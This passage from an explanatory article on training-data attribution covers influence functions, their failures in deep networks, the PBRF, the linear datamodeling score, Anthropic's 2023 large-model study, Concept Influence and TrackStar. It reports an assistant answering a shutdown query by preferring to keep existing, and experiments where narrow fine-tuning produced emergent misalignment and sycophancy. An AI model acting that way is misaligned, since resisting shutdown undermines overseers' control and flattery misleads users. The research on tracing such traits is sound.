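Koh and Liang also showed that the scores could help with debugging. In one case, they trained a model to predict whether diabetic patients would return to hospital, using data on about 20,000 people. They kept only four children in the data, three of whom had been readmitted, and the model made mistakes about many other children. For one of those mistakes, each of the four children was 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient. The model's coefficients hadn't revealed the problem, because 14 of its 127 features had larger coefficients than the one for being a child.

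Influential training examples don't have to resemble the query. When a network correctly recognized a photo of a fish, some of the most helpful training images were photos of dogs. The Hessian partly explains such results. In a model that distinguished 1s from 7s, leaving the Hessian out of the calculation made every training 7 appear to help the model recognize another 7, though many of them made recognition worse.

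### Where deep networks break the assumptions

A deep network usually has many minima instead of one. A small change to the example with three numbers shows why this is a problem. Suppose the model has two weights, $a$ and $b$, and predicts their sum. The best sum is still 3, but $a=1$ and $b=2$ is as good as $a=0$ and $b=3$. Raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount doesn't change the loss, so the loss is flat in that direction. The Hessian is

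$$H=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

and has no inverse. Mathematicians call such a matrix singular, and trying to invert it is like dividing by zero. In this example it hardly matters which minimum training finds, because they all give the same prediction. Two versions of a language model can have the same training loss and still answer a new question differently.

The usual remedy is damping, which adds a small number $\lambda$ to each entry on the Hessian's diagonal. With $\lambda=0.01$, the formula predicts that removing the 6 lowers $a+b$ from 3 to about 2.005, close to the 2 it predicted with one weight. With $\lambda=2$, it predicts 2.5. The estimate therefore depends on $\lambda$, which the researcher chooses. Deng and colleagues point out that $\lambda$ is hard to tune when nobody knows the true effects, and cite research in which too small a value made the scores much less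 accurate.

The loss of a deep network can also curve downward in some directions, which gives its Hessian negative eigenvalues. Many researchers therefore replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix, which keeps the curvature of the loss as a function of the model's outputs but treats those outputs as linear in the weights. For the usual losses, this matrix has no negative eigenvalues, and damping makes it invertible.

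Unfinished training causes a different problem. Developers often stop before reaching a minimum, to save computation or avoid overfitting, so the gradient at the final weights isn't zero. If they then remove an example and continue training, the model changes partly because the example is gone and partly because it has trained for longer. Basu and colleagues took a network trained on the 1.2 million photos in ImageNet and trained it for two more passes without removing any. The loss on one test photo fell by 0.679, a change that could easily hide the effect of removing one training photo.

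The formula also does not account for when the model was trained on a document. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, note that this is awkward for a model trained in stages, because the final weights may no longer be optimal for the data from the first stage. A chatbot trained on web pages and then on sample conversations is one example. Their method, SOURCE, uses several copies of the model saved at different points in training.

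### How fragile are the estimates?

Basu and colleagues tested influence functions on a range of networks. The first, trained on measurements of 150 iris flowers, was small enough for them to compute the Hessian exactly. With weight decay, a penalty on large weights that makes the loss curve upward more, the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.97. Without weight decay, the Hessian was singular and the correlation fell to 0.51, even with damping. Widening the network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it.

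On handwritten digits, the ordinary correlation was 0.95 for the same kind of small network that Koh and Liang had used, but 0.24 for ResNet-50, a much deeper one. These figures are for the test image with the highest loss. Across test images, the small network's rank correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.92. The formula was much less accurate for training images with low influence scores than for those with the highest scores. On ImageNet, correlations were below 0.15 for both test photos that Basu and colleagues tried. They concluded that influence functions in deep learning are "fragile", though they doubted whether removing one photo out of 1.2 million could give a reliable comparison.

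Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, reproduced only some of these findings. They repeated the iris experiment 50 times and found no significant effect of depth or width, but the influence estimates did become much less accurate in larger image networks. They suspected that the retraining procedure was responsible, because the loss of a more complex network fluctuated during retraining, a sign that it had left its original minimum. If so, a low correlation may partly reflect an unsuitable test.

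### What the formula approximates instead

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, set out to measure where the mismatch comes from. They started with full leave-one-out retraining and changed one thing at a time until they arrived at the influence estimate. At each step, they measured how far the network's outputs moved on the training data. The table shows their results for an image classifier trained on pictures of clothing and for a small language model:

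| What changed | Image classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining starts from the finished weights instead of the initial ones | 2.97 | 57.9 |
| Damping keeps the weights close to their finished values | 0.39 | 30.8 |
| The procedure excludes the effect of training for longer | 0.41 | 61.7 |
| A straight line replaces the true response to removal | 0.00 | 5.0 |
| The program only approximates the inverse Hessian | 0.01 | 3.3 |

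The columns use different scales, so figures can be compared only within a column. Most of the mismatch comes from the first three rows, where the quantity being estimated changes. The last two rows are small errors in the calculation. For logistic regression, all five were close to zero.

The first row conflicts with a check by Basu and colleagues, who found that retraining from the finished weights was close to retraining from scratch. Bae and colleagues found a large difference between the two in most of the deep networks they tried, so a good match with retraining from the finished weights isn't strong evidence of a match with retraining from scratch.

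After the first three changes, what remains is the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. It starts from the finished weights $\theta^s$, whether or not training has reached a minimum. It then raises the loss on one example while penalizing changes to the model's predictions on the training data and to its weights. Let $y_i(\theta)$ be the model's output on example $i$. The PBRF is

$$\theta_{\text{PBRF}}(\varepsilon)=\arg\min_\theta\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}D_i\big(y_i(\theta),\,y_i(\theta^s)\big)-\varepsilon\,L(z,\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2$$

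with $\varepsilon=1/n$ for removal. The sign of $\varepsilon$ is the reverse of Koh and Liang's. The last term is the damping. $D_i$ is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far the loss at the new output lies above a straight line that touches the loss curve at the old output:

$$D_i(y,y^s)=\ell_i(y)-\ell_i(y^s)-\nabla \ell_i(y^s)^{\top}(y-y^s)$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$ as a function of the output, and $D_i$ is zero when the output hasn't changed. For the usual losses, the first term of the PBRF has the same effect as replacing every correct answer in the training data with the model's own prediction. The finished model is then already at a minimum, so training for longer wouldn't change it.

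Suppose someone trains on 1, 2 and 6 but stops early, at $\theta=2.4$. Continuing to convergence would take $\theta$ to 3 with all three numbers and to 1.5 without the 6, a difference of 1.5. The PBRF replaces all three targets with 2.4 and then raises the loss on the 6. Without damping, this takes $\theta$ to 0.6, a change of 1.8. The PBRF isolates the effect of one example from the effect of longer training, but it doesn't give the same number as leaving the example out.

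Bae and colleagues compared influence estimates with retraining and with the PBRF on five image networks, using randomly chosen training examples. The correlations with retraining from the initial weights ranged from −0.55 to 0.45. With the PBRF, they ranged from 0.81 to 0.99, although the lowest rank correlation was 0.52. In another test, on four small datasets, they continued training once with the example and once without it, and took the difference between the two results. This difference had correlations of 0.52 to 0.92 with the influence estimates, compared with 0.05 to 0.44 when they ran only the training without the example. Longer training therefore caused much of the apparent failure in those tests.

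Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions give "accurate answers to a different question". This supports the calculation, but not the original claim about what it measures. For finding mislabeled examples, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) may be as useful as leave-one-out retraining, as they argue. But to learn what a chatbot would have said if it had not been trained on a certain book, we need the result of training without the book. The PBRF describes a trained chatbot that has been adjusted to do worse on the book while most of its other predictions stay the same. A close match between an influence score and the PBRF therefore doesn't show that the answer depended on the book.

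The new interpretation has nevertheless become common. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopts it for large language models, and *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the damped Gauss-Newton formula as exact for the PBRF. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, says the original formula performs poorly in practice and presents the PBRF as a way to avoid its unrealistic assumptions.

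### Testing many removals at once

Chance differences between training runs can easily hide the effect of removing one example, but removing half the data has a much larger effect. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) trained many models on random subsets of a dataset and found that a simple sum could predict a model's output from the list of its training examples. Park and colleagues turned this idea into the linear datamodeling score (LDS), a test that *ContextCite* later applied to sentences in a model's input.

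The test draws $m$ random subsets of the training data, $S_1$ to $S_m$, and trains a model on each. Let $f$ be the output of interest and $\tau(z)$ the method's score for example $z$, with a positive score meaning that including $z$ raises $f$. The method's prediction for a subset is the sum of the scores of its examples. The LDS is the rank correlation $\rho$ between the actual outputs and the predictions:

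$$\text{LDS}=\rho\Big(\big\{f(\hat\theta_{S_j})\big\}_{j=1}^{m},\;\big\{\textstyle\sum_{z\in S_j}\tau(z)\big\}_{j=1}^{m}\Big)$$

A score of 1 means that the method ranked all the subsets correctly, and 0 means that its ranking was no better than chance.

With the numbers 1, 2 and 6 and the query at 5, including the 6 lowers the query's loss, so its score is −2. The scores of 1 and 2 are 1.33 and 0.67. There are only three subsets of two numbers:

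| Training data | Sum of scores | Actual loss on the query |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2.00 | 6.125 |
| 1 and 6 | −0.67 | 1.125 |
| 2 and 6 | −1.33 | 0.5 |

The two columns have the same order, so the LDS is a perfect 1, even though the formula predicted less than half of the true effect of removing the 6. The LDS measures how well a method ranks outcomes, not how accurately it predicts their size. That is enough for finding the most important documents, but it would be a poor basis for deciding how much to pay each author.

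Each of these subsets leaves out only one number. When the subsets leave out half the data, the LDS also tests whether individual effects add up, which leave-one-out tests can't do. Influence functions assume that these effects add up, but duplicate documents break this assumption, just as duplicate passages do in a model's input. Some random subsets will lack both copies, and a method that scores each copy near zero will mispredict the results for those subsets.

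Researchers can also reuse the same trained models to test any number of methods and queries. Park and colleagues trained five models on each of 100 random halves of the data and averaged the five outputs to reduce noise. Influence functions did badly in Park and colleagues' tests with deep networks. On a set of small photos, the influence scores had a correlation of only 0.03 with scores fitted directly to the outputs of retrained models. Their own method, TRAK, treats a network as a kind of logistic regression and averages over trained copies. It reached a correlation of 0.26 with 100 copies.

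Training a small image classifier 500 times is practical. *dattri* (2024), a software library for data attribution, uses only 50 models, each trained on half the data, while Bae, Lin and colleagues retrained up to 100 times on each of 100 subsets. A large language model takes too much compute to retrain this many times. For such models, the library that *Bergson* (2026) describes offers a less compute-intensive check of whether a method finds training text that logically implies a given fact. This check measures support for the fact rather than causal contribution.

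## Influence functions on large models: Anthropic's 2023 study and its successors

Before 2023, nobody had applied influence functions to a model with more than about 300 million weights. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Roger Grosse, Juhan Bae and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, extended the method to language models with up to 52 billion weights. This had been impractical because it required computing a gradient for every training passage and multiplying the query's gradient by the inverse Hessian, which could take thousands of steps per query with Koh and Liang's approach.

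### Making the Hessian small enough to invert

For the first calculation, Grosse and colleagues used eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (EK-FAC). It approximates the Gauss-Newton matrix, the usual replacement for the Hessian, in three steps.

First, the program treats the network's layers separately and ignores how weights in different layers interact. A layer that turns 1,000 input numbers into 1,000 output numbers has a weight for each pair of input and output, or 1 million weights. Its curvature matrix has an entry for each pair of weights, or 1 trillion entries.

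Next, the program breaks this matrix down into two small ones. The gradient for the weight from input $i$ to output $j$ is $a_i s_j$, where $a_i$ is the value of the input and $s_j$ is the slope of the loss with respect to the output. The entry for a pair of weights is therefore the average of a product of four numbers. The approximation replaces it with the product of two averages:

$$\mathbb E[\,a_i a_k\, s_j s_l\,]\;\approx\;\mathbb E[\,a_i a_k\,]\cdot\mathbb E[\,s_j s_l\,]$$

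This would be exact if the inputs were statistically independent of the slopes. The averages for the inputs fit into a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix $A$, and those for the outputs fit into another, $S$. Multiplying every entry of $A$ by every entry of $S$ gives the approximation of the full matrix, called the Kronecker product $A\otimes S$. Its inverse is the Kronecker product of the two small inverses, so the program can work with the 2 million entries of $A$ and $S$ instead of writing out all 1 trillion entries of the full matrix. The number of operations needed to invert a matrix grows with the cube of its width, so inverting the two small matrices takes roughly 2 billion operations instead of a billion billion.

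The last step corrects the eigenvalues. Each eigenvector of a curvature matrix is a direction, and its eigenvalue is the curvature along that direction. This layer has 1 million eigenvectors. In $A\otimes S$, every eigenvalue is one of $A$'s 1,000 eigenvalues times one of $S$'s, so 2,000 numbers determine all 1 million. EK-FAC keeps the directions but measures the curvature along each one separately, as the average squared size of the gradient in that direction. The program stores 3 million numbers for the layer, with 1 million for $A$'s eigenvectors, 1 million for $S$'s, and 1 million for the corrected eigenvalues. To apply damping, it adds $\lambda$ to every eigenvalue.

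That is three times as many numbers as the layer has weights. When one side of the layer is four times as wide as the other, as is common in language models, it is 5.25 times as many. For the 52-billion-weight model, Grosse and colleagues also had to split $A$ and $S$ into two blocks each to save memory.

In *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) timed EK-FAC on a tiny language model with about 1.6 million weights. Setup took 1.2 hours, and scoring 500 passages for one query then took 3.6 seconds. An iterative method, which they used as the standard of accuracy, took about 15 minutes per query, so EK-FAC takes less total time after about five queries. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.61, which makes EK-FAC a fairly rough approximation even of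 the influence formula.

Grosse and colleagues checked their scores against the PBRF, the adjusted model that influence functions approximate in practice. On several small networks and a language model with 810 million weights, EK-FAC was about as accurate as the older iterative method, and both were more accurate than a formula that ignored curvature. They didn't retrain a large model without the passages they found, and they left open how well the PBRF captures what happens in training.

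### Which text and which weights

Computing gradients for a whole pretraining corpus would cost as much as pretraining, which was millions of dollars at the time, and a simple approach would repeat this for every query. One shortcut was to use a keyword formula closely related to BM25 to pick the 10,000 passages that best matched the query, and compute gradients only for those. This excludes passages that affect an answer without sharing its words.

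For most of the experiments, the researchers instead scanned unfiltered text for dozens of queries at once. A passage's gradient doesn't depend on the query, so the program can compute it once and compare it with many query gradients. The query gradients have to stay in memory and would normally take up far too much space, so the program compresses them. For the layer with 1,000 inputs and outputs, it replaces the 1 million numbers of a query's gradient with the product of a 1,000-by-32 matrix and a 32-by-1,000 matrix, which have 64,000 entries in total. The compression barely changed the scores.

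The scans covered at least 10 million passages of 512 tokens each, or about 5 billion tokens. This was a fraction of the pretraining text, so the scans probably missed more influential passages than the ones they found.

The calculation also left out the attention layers, which it treated as fixed. It covered only the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and contain most of a model's weights. Earlier research had located factual knowledge in these layers. In Bao and colleagues' tiny model, attention layers held 25% of the weights they analysed and contributed 14.5% of the influence, so leaving them out loses some influence, but not a great deal.

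Many of the queries were replies from an early version of Anthropic's assistant. That model was larger than any of the four in the study and had been fine-tuned, or trained further after pretraining. The influence scores therefore show which passages make a smaller, pretrained model more likely to give a reply, but not why the assistant gave it.

### Findings from 2023

Influence was fairly concentrated, but not in just a handful of passages. In the model with 22 billion weights, the top 1% of passages accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), states this more strongly, attributing most of the influence to a small fraction of the data. If that fraction is 1%, the claim is true only for queries at the top of the range.

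Even the highest-scoring passages had small effects. A score of 1 means that adding another copy of the passage to the training data would multiply the probability of the whole response by about 2.7. For the eight queries that the researchers plotted for the largest model, no passage reached 1 and very few exceeded 0.1. Those responses apparently depended on many passages that each contributed a little.

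This could also happen if the method were bad at detecting copied text, so the researchers tested it on six famous passages that the assistant could complete. The top results always contained the exact words. The highest score was 0.452 for the Gettysburg Address but only 0.009 for the opening line of *Anna Karenina*, so a low score doesn't rule out memorization. Presumably so many pages quote Tolstoy's line that one more would hardly matter.

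The clearest pattern was that the most influential passages changed with model size. In one query, a user asked the assistant to consent to being shut down, and it replied that it would prefer to continue existing and learning. For the model with 810 million weights, one of the most influential passages was about Israeli coalition politics and happened to contain the words "continue existing". For the model with 52 billion weights, the top passage was a scene from a science fiction novel in which a spaceship's computer asks why its crew has to leave. Another influential passage for the larger model described a man close to dying of thirst in the desert.

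A question about how many hair clips a girl had sold gave a similar result. The smaller model's influential passages included a legal text about the clips that hold an elevator cable, while the larger model's included worked solutions to other maths problems.

Influence across languages was also stronger in larger models. The researchers translated the shutdown query into Korean and Turkish, then measured how much the ten most influential English passages affected the translated replies. These passages had almost no effect in the smallest model, and their effect grew with model size.

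Influence depended surprisingly strongly on word order. Grosse and colleagues made up a country and tested sentences that could teach a model to complete "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was" with "Zorald Pfaff". Sentences that put the office before the name had high influence, even when the wording varied. "Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia" had much less. Removing the office from that sentence did not change its influence, so all of that influence came from the name.

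Translation followed the same pattern. For an English-to-Mandarin translation query, a passage with English sentences followed by their Mandarin translations scored 0.116. When the order was reversed, the passage scored 0.030, not much more than the Mandarin text alone.

This pattern is a problem for tracing facts. For example, "Warsaw is the capital of Poland" might get a low score for the completion "The capital of Poland is Warsaw", although both state the same fact. The researchers suggest this happens because a model handles text it has already read mainly in its lower layers and the word it is about to predict mainly in its upper layers, so what it learns about Warsaw in one role may not carry over to the other. They add that full training might still teach a model to connect the two orders in ways that influence functions miss.

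### Same words or same meaning?

Later papers describe influence functions in nearly opposite ways. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) cites the 2023 study for showing that larger models rely on text with a more abstract connection to the answer. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) argues that influence scores for a single query tend to favour text that superficially resembles the query.

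In the 2023 study, the top passages for the smallest model mostly shared words with the query, while those for the largest mostly shared its themes. Simple facts were an exception. For the query "Inflation is often measured using the Consumer Price Index", the top passages for models of every size often contained that fact, usually in similar words. The result also depended on which layers the researchers used. With only the lower or upper third of the 52-billion-weight model's layers, the top passage for this query mentioned the Consumer Price Index by name. With only the middle third, the top passage discussed consumer confidence, trade deficits and other economic indicators, but not that index.

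The examples of shared themes also come from a filtered list. Many high-scoring passages seemed irrelevant to the query, and nearly all of their influence typically came from a few tokens. Grosse and colleagues marked these passages as spurious and usually displayed the highest-ranked one that remained. They say they don't know whether the marked passages reflect errors in the method or real influence. If the influence was real, surface matches matter more than the printed examples suggest. However, paid raters read the top results for seven queries, including results marked as spurious, and found most of them relevant.

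Whether influence functions find text with similar words or similar meanings depends on the model's size, the layers examined and the kind of query, so citing the study for only one of these results would be a mistake.

### Facts and procedures

Ruis and colleagues used the same method to compare how models recall facts with how they solve maths problems. They studied two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, trained on the same data. They sampled 5 million passages from that data, totalling about 2.5 billion tokens, and ranked them by their influence on each model's answers to 80 questions.

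Forty questions asked for facts, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and the other 40 required simple calculations. The smaller model did two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, the larger one solved linear equations, and both calculated the slope of a line through two points. Each model could do its tasks with at least 80% accuracy. The researchers measured influence on the whole answer, including the working.

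Then they looked for the answers among the most influential passages:

| | 7 billion weights | 35 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 passages | 55% | 30% |
| Reasoning questions with the answer in the top 500 passages | 7.4% | 0% |
| Slope questions with a method for finding slopes in the top 100 | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

The larger model's lower figure for facts probably reflects harder questions, such as when the Beinecke Library opened. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the researchers did find passages in the sample that contained the result of at least one step, such as 7 − 4 = 3, but these ranked below the top 500.

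The passages that ranked highly for the slope questions showed how to do the calculation. One was a JavaScript function that divides the difference between the $y$ values by the difference between the $x$ values, and another was a multiple-choice exam question about the same formula. Passages from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, were about ten times as common at the top of the reasoning rankings as in the training data.

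A passage that helped with one slope question tended to help with the others too, but a passage's influence on one factual question usually didn't predict its influence on another. To test whether similar wording was responsible, Ruis and colleagues ran control questions that resembled the maths problems but required no reasoning, and most of the correlation disappeared. Some of the remaining correlation came from how the models laid out their steps.

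Individual passages also had less influence on reasoning than on facts, relative to the amount of information in the answer. Someone tracing an answer about the Beinecke Library might therefore find the page that states the date, while someone tracing an answer about a slope would find many pages that each teach the method but don't contain the answer.

The main weakness is that the sample was only a small part of the pretraining data, and Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that the models might depend on rare passages it missed. They think this unlikely for such basic arithmetic, and the number of relevant passages near the top of the rankings supports them. Their method also ignored what the models learned from fine-tuning. In a separate check, they removed the highest-scoring examples from a fine-tuning dataset and trained again, which lowered accuracy more than removing random examples did.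 Nobody has removed the passages that teach how to find slopes from the pretraining data to see whether the models could still find them.

### Tracing a trait

These results show a limit of knowledge stores. A store can contain the slope formula, and a log can record that a model fetched it, but no record contains the ability to apply the formula to new numbers. The same is true of dispositions, such as a tendency to flatter users. Finding the source of a skill or disposition requires going back to the training data.

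But a trait is hard to capture in a single query. If a model gives a flattering reply about a user's poem, ordinary influence functions identify training examples that make the particular words of the reply more likely, and these may be texts about poetry. In February 2026, Kowal and colleagues introduced Concept Influence, which uses a direction inside the model as the query instead of the words.

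The direction is a vector $v$. At a certain layer, the model's vectors for flattering replies lie further along $v$ than its vectors for other replies. If $a(x)$ is the model's vector for a reply $x$, the product $v\cdot a(x)$ measures how strongly the trait is present. The influence of a training example $z$, written with Koh and Liang's sign, is then

$$\mathcal I_v(z)=-\nabla_\theta\big(v\cdot a(x)\big)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta).$$

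The only change from the ordinary formula is that the strength of the trait replaces the loss on the reply. A positive score means that giving the example more weight would strengthen the trait. The method still needs replies in which to measure the trait, and the researchers used those in which the fine-tuned model displayed it most clearly.

Kowal and colleagues tested it on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad example makes a model behave badly in general. For example, a model trained on insecure code may give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Their four datasets contained extreme opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code and wrong answers to maths problems, and half of each dataset was harmless examples. They fine-tuned two models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, and another language model scored the replies from 0 to 100 for how "evil" or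 sycophantic they were.

The researchers then ranked the training examples by influence and fine-tuned again on subsets of them. Removing the highest-ranked examples made the models substantially less evil. Training on only the top 10% to 20% could make them more evil than training on everything. Training on the full insecure-code dataset gave an evil score of about 1, while training on its most influential part gave a score roughly ten times as high.

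For evil behaviour in the 7-billion-weight model, Concept Influence beat ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. It wasn't always the best method in the other tests, and in their abstract the researchers claim only comparable performance. Because the attention layers alone gave similar results with less memory, the researchers used only those layers, which Anthropic's study had left out.

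These results are better than one might expect from *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), in which Li, Zhao and colleagues found that influence functions did poorly in most of their tests. They blame errors in approximating the inverse Hessian, fine-tuning that may not have converged and, more fundamentally, the fact that changing a model's weights doesn't necessarily change its behaviour. Kowal and colleagues had an easier task in that they were looking for a strong effect. Half of their data was harmful by design, and they removed large groups of examples at once.

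Concept Influence itself is no faster than an ordinary influence function. The speedup of more than 20 times that the paper reports belongs to a shortcut called the Vector Filter:

| Method | What it measures for a training example | Time for 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | Estimated effect on the reply | 1,161 seconds |
| Concept Influence | Estimated effect on the trait | 1,170 seconds |
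| Projection Difference | How much more of the trait the example has than the model's own reply to the same prompt | 142 seconds |
| Vector Filter | How much of the trait the example has | 57 seconds |

The times for the top two rows don't include preparing the inverse Hessian. Kowal and colleagues derive the shortcuts from Concept Influence by dropping first the Hessian, then the terms that describe how a change in the weights would carry over from the training example to the reply. The Vector Filter keeps only $v\cdot a(z)$, which requires no gradients. It measures whether an example looks evil rather than estimating the effect of training on it.

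That works well if evil examples cause evil behaviour, but not if the cause looks different from the effect, a problem known as distribution shift. Developers most need help in these cases, because the cause is surprising. A wrong answer to a school maths problem doesn't look evil, yet training on many of them can still raise a model's evil score. On that dataset, the Vector Filter sometimes failed completely to identify the harmful examples. Concept Influence and ordinary influence functions, which use gradients, were more reliable than both the Vector Filter and Projection Difference.

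The Vector Filter, which needs less compute, performed better in a more ordinary setting. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned a model on OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations written by volunteers, of which about 2% to 3% are toxic. Training on the whole collection raised the model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% of examples that the Vector Filter rated safest also gave an instruction-following score of 67, with an evil score of 0.8. All these evil scores are very low on a scale of 100, so the test is stronger evidence that the filter saves data than that it prevents serious harm.

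### From fine-tuning back to pretraining

Kowal and colleagues trace behaviour to fine-tuning data, but a fine-tuned model learned most of its facts in pretraining. Bao and colleagues extend the ordinary formula from one round of training to two by assuming that fine-tuning keeps the weights close to where pretraining left them. They add a penalty to the fine-tuning loss, $\frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta_{\text{pt}}\rVert^2$, which grows as the weights move away from the pretrained weights $\theta_{\text{pt}}$. The influence of a pretraining document $z$ on an answer $x$ from the fine-tuned model becomes

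$$\mathcal I(z,x)=\nabla L(x,\theta_{\text{ft}})^{\top}\,(H_{\text{ft}}+\alpha I)^{-1}\,H_{\text{pt}}^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta_{\text{pt}}).$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The document's gradient and the pretraining Hessian $H_{\text{pt}}$ give the shift in the pretrained weights. The fine-tuning Hessian $H_{\text{ft}}$ converts this into a shift in the fine-tuned weights $\theta_{\text{ft}}$, and the answer's gradient converts that into a change in the loss. A positive score means the document helped. The program approximates both Hessians with EK-FAC.

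Real fine-tuning usually doesn't include such a penalty, so the researchers measured how far the weights had moved in two pairs of published models. The distance was at most 8% of the size of the original weights in one pair and around 1% in the other. This makes the assumption plausible, though a small shift in the weights can change a model's behaviour a lot.

A test with BLOOMZ, a fine-tuned model with 560 million weights, measured how well the method could find sentences that state the answer to a factual question. With little damping, it did better than both BM25 and the formula for a single round of training. With more damping, its advantage over the single-round formula nearly disappeared. Bao and colleagues admit that even the best results were far from perfect. The test also provides little evidence about what caused the model's answers, because the sentences came from a separate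 collection. The researchers confirmed only that nearly all the answers appeared somewhere in the model's pretraining data, not that the model had trained on those sentences.

They also tried the method on Dolly, a fine-tuned model with about 3 billion weights. When they asked where fortune cookies come from, the model wrongly answered China. The Wikipedia article that the method ranked most influential says the cookies are not a Chinese tradition and describes a very similar cookie from 19th-century Japan. The article's mention of Chinese restaurants may have contributed to the wrong answer. But the method had considered only articles close in meaning to the question, so the top result would be on the right subject whether or not it had affected the answer.

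## TrackStar: tracing facts through a whole pretraining corpus, and what it costs

Bao and colleagues' shortlist of articles may have left out the real source of the fortune-cookie answer. Scoring every training passage would avoid that problem but require far more computation, and a keyword search may do better for simple facts.

### Gradients against keyword search

Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, built the first benchmark for fact tracing. To get facts whose source they knew, they found facts that a pretrained model, mT5-base, got wrong, and fine-tuned it on Wikipedia sentences stating them. If the model then got a fact right, it had presumably learned it from the sentences stating it, so a good tracing method should rank those sentences first.

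Influence functions required too much computation, so the researchers used TracIn, a simpler method that leaves out the Hessian. At a few points in training, TracIn takes the dot product of the loss gradients for a training sentence and for the question. If the two gradients point in the same direction, a training step on the sentence also lowers the loss on the question.

Even TracIn was too slow to score every sentence, so for each question the researchers scored only the correct sentences and up to 300 others: the top 100 from BM25, 100 with the same answer and 100 chosen at random. This made the task easier for TracIn, but BM25 still did better. On a scale where 1 means that a correct sentence always comes first and 0.5 means that it always comes second, BM25 scored 0.78, TracIn scored 0.62, and TracIn combined with a measure of similarity in meaning scored 0.68. The combined method found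 about as many of the correct sentences in its first ten results as BM25 did, so BM25's lead was mostly at the very top of the list.

Oddly, TracIn scored 0.62 with gradients from pretraining but only 0.49 with gradients from fine-tuning, which is when the model learned the facts. This casts doubt on how much of its success came from tracing.

BM25 benefited when questions and sentences shared words. Akyürek and colleagues invented facts about things called "entity-4" or "IV-entity" and varied the wording. On these facts, TracIn always ranked a correct sentence first, and 99.5% of its top ten sentences were correct, compared with 52% of BM25's. *FASTTRACK* (2024) reports that BM25 also did much worse on the real facts after a program reworded the questions.

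The short candidate lists mattered a great deal. Chang and colleagues later tested TRAK, Park and colleagues' method, on the same kind of task. It scored 0.40 with 300 wrong candidates per question, but only 0.001 when the candidates were all 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences in their collection.

### How TrackStar ranks a passage

Chang and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, designed TrackStar to work without a shortlist. They trained a model with 8 billion weights on C4, a collection of English web text with 160 billion tokens in 365 million passages. Their test used 5,415 facts, each with a prompt such as "Carleton College is located in the following country:" and the correct answer, "USA". For each fact, TrackStar ranks all 365 million passages:

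1. The program computes the gradient of the loss on each passage, for nearly all of the model's weights. For a question, it uses only the loss on the answer.
2. It divides each number in the gradient by the typical size of that weight's gradient, which the training software had already estimated. Otherwise a few weights with very large gradients would dominate.
3. It compresses the result to 65,536 numbers by random projection.
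4. It corrects for curvature.
5. It scales the result to length 1.
6. It multiplies the passage's numbers by the question's and adds up the products. The passages with the highest totals come first.

In symbols, the score of passage $z$ for question $q$ is

$$\frac{G(z)}{\lVert G(z)\rVert}\cdot\frac{G(q)}{\lVert G(q)\rVert},\qquad G(z)=R^{-1/2}\,P\,\frac{\nabla L(z,\theta)}{\sqrt{V}}$$

where $V$ holds the average squared gradient of each weight, $P$ is the projection and $R$ describes the curvature.

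In a random projection, each new number is a random mixture of the old ones. Two long vectors that point in similar directions will usually still point in similar directions after the same mixing. TrackStar multiplies the gradient for each group of layers, which is a large matrix, by one random matrix on the left and another on the right. This leaves a 64-by-64 matrix with 4,096 numbers. The 16 groups together give 65,536 numbers.

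TrackStar compresses each passage's gradient with a random projection. Because the projection doesn't depend on the query, the program can compress each gradient once, save it and reuse it for any later query. Anthropic's 2023 study compressed the query gradients instead, so each new batch of queries required computing the passage gradients again.

The curvature correction is unusual in that Chang and colleagues estimate $R$ from a mixture of training passages and test questions. Many of the questions contain the words "is located in the following country", so their gradients are partly alike, and passages that merely resemble this template would otherwise rank highly for all of them. Using the mixture gives less weight to about 1,000 directions that the questions have in common, so the ranking depends more on Carleton College.

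Scaling gradients to length 1 made the biggest difference. Without this step or the curvature correction, a passage stating the fact was in the top ten for only 1.5% of facts, because long, irrelevant passages with large gradients ranked above the relevant ones. Scaling alone raised the figure to 39.3%, and adding the curvature correction raised it to 51.5%. However, the scaled score can only rank passages and no longer estimates how much the answer would change without a given passage.

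### Stating a fact and changing the answer

Chang and colleagues compared TrackStar with BM25 and with Gecko, a model that searches by similarity of meaning:

| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability after training on a top-ten passage |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83 points |
| Gecko | 82.6% | 0.54 points |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 points |

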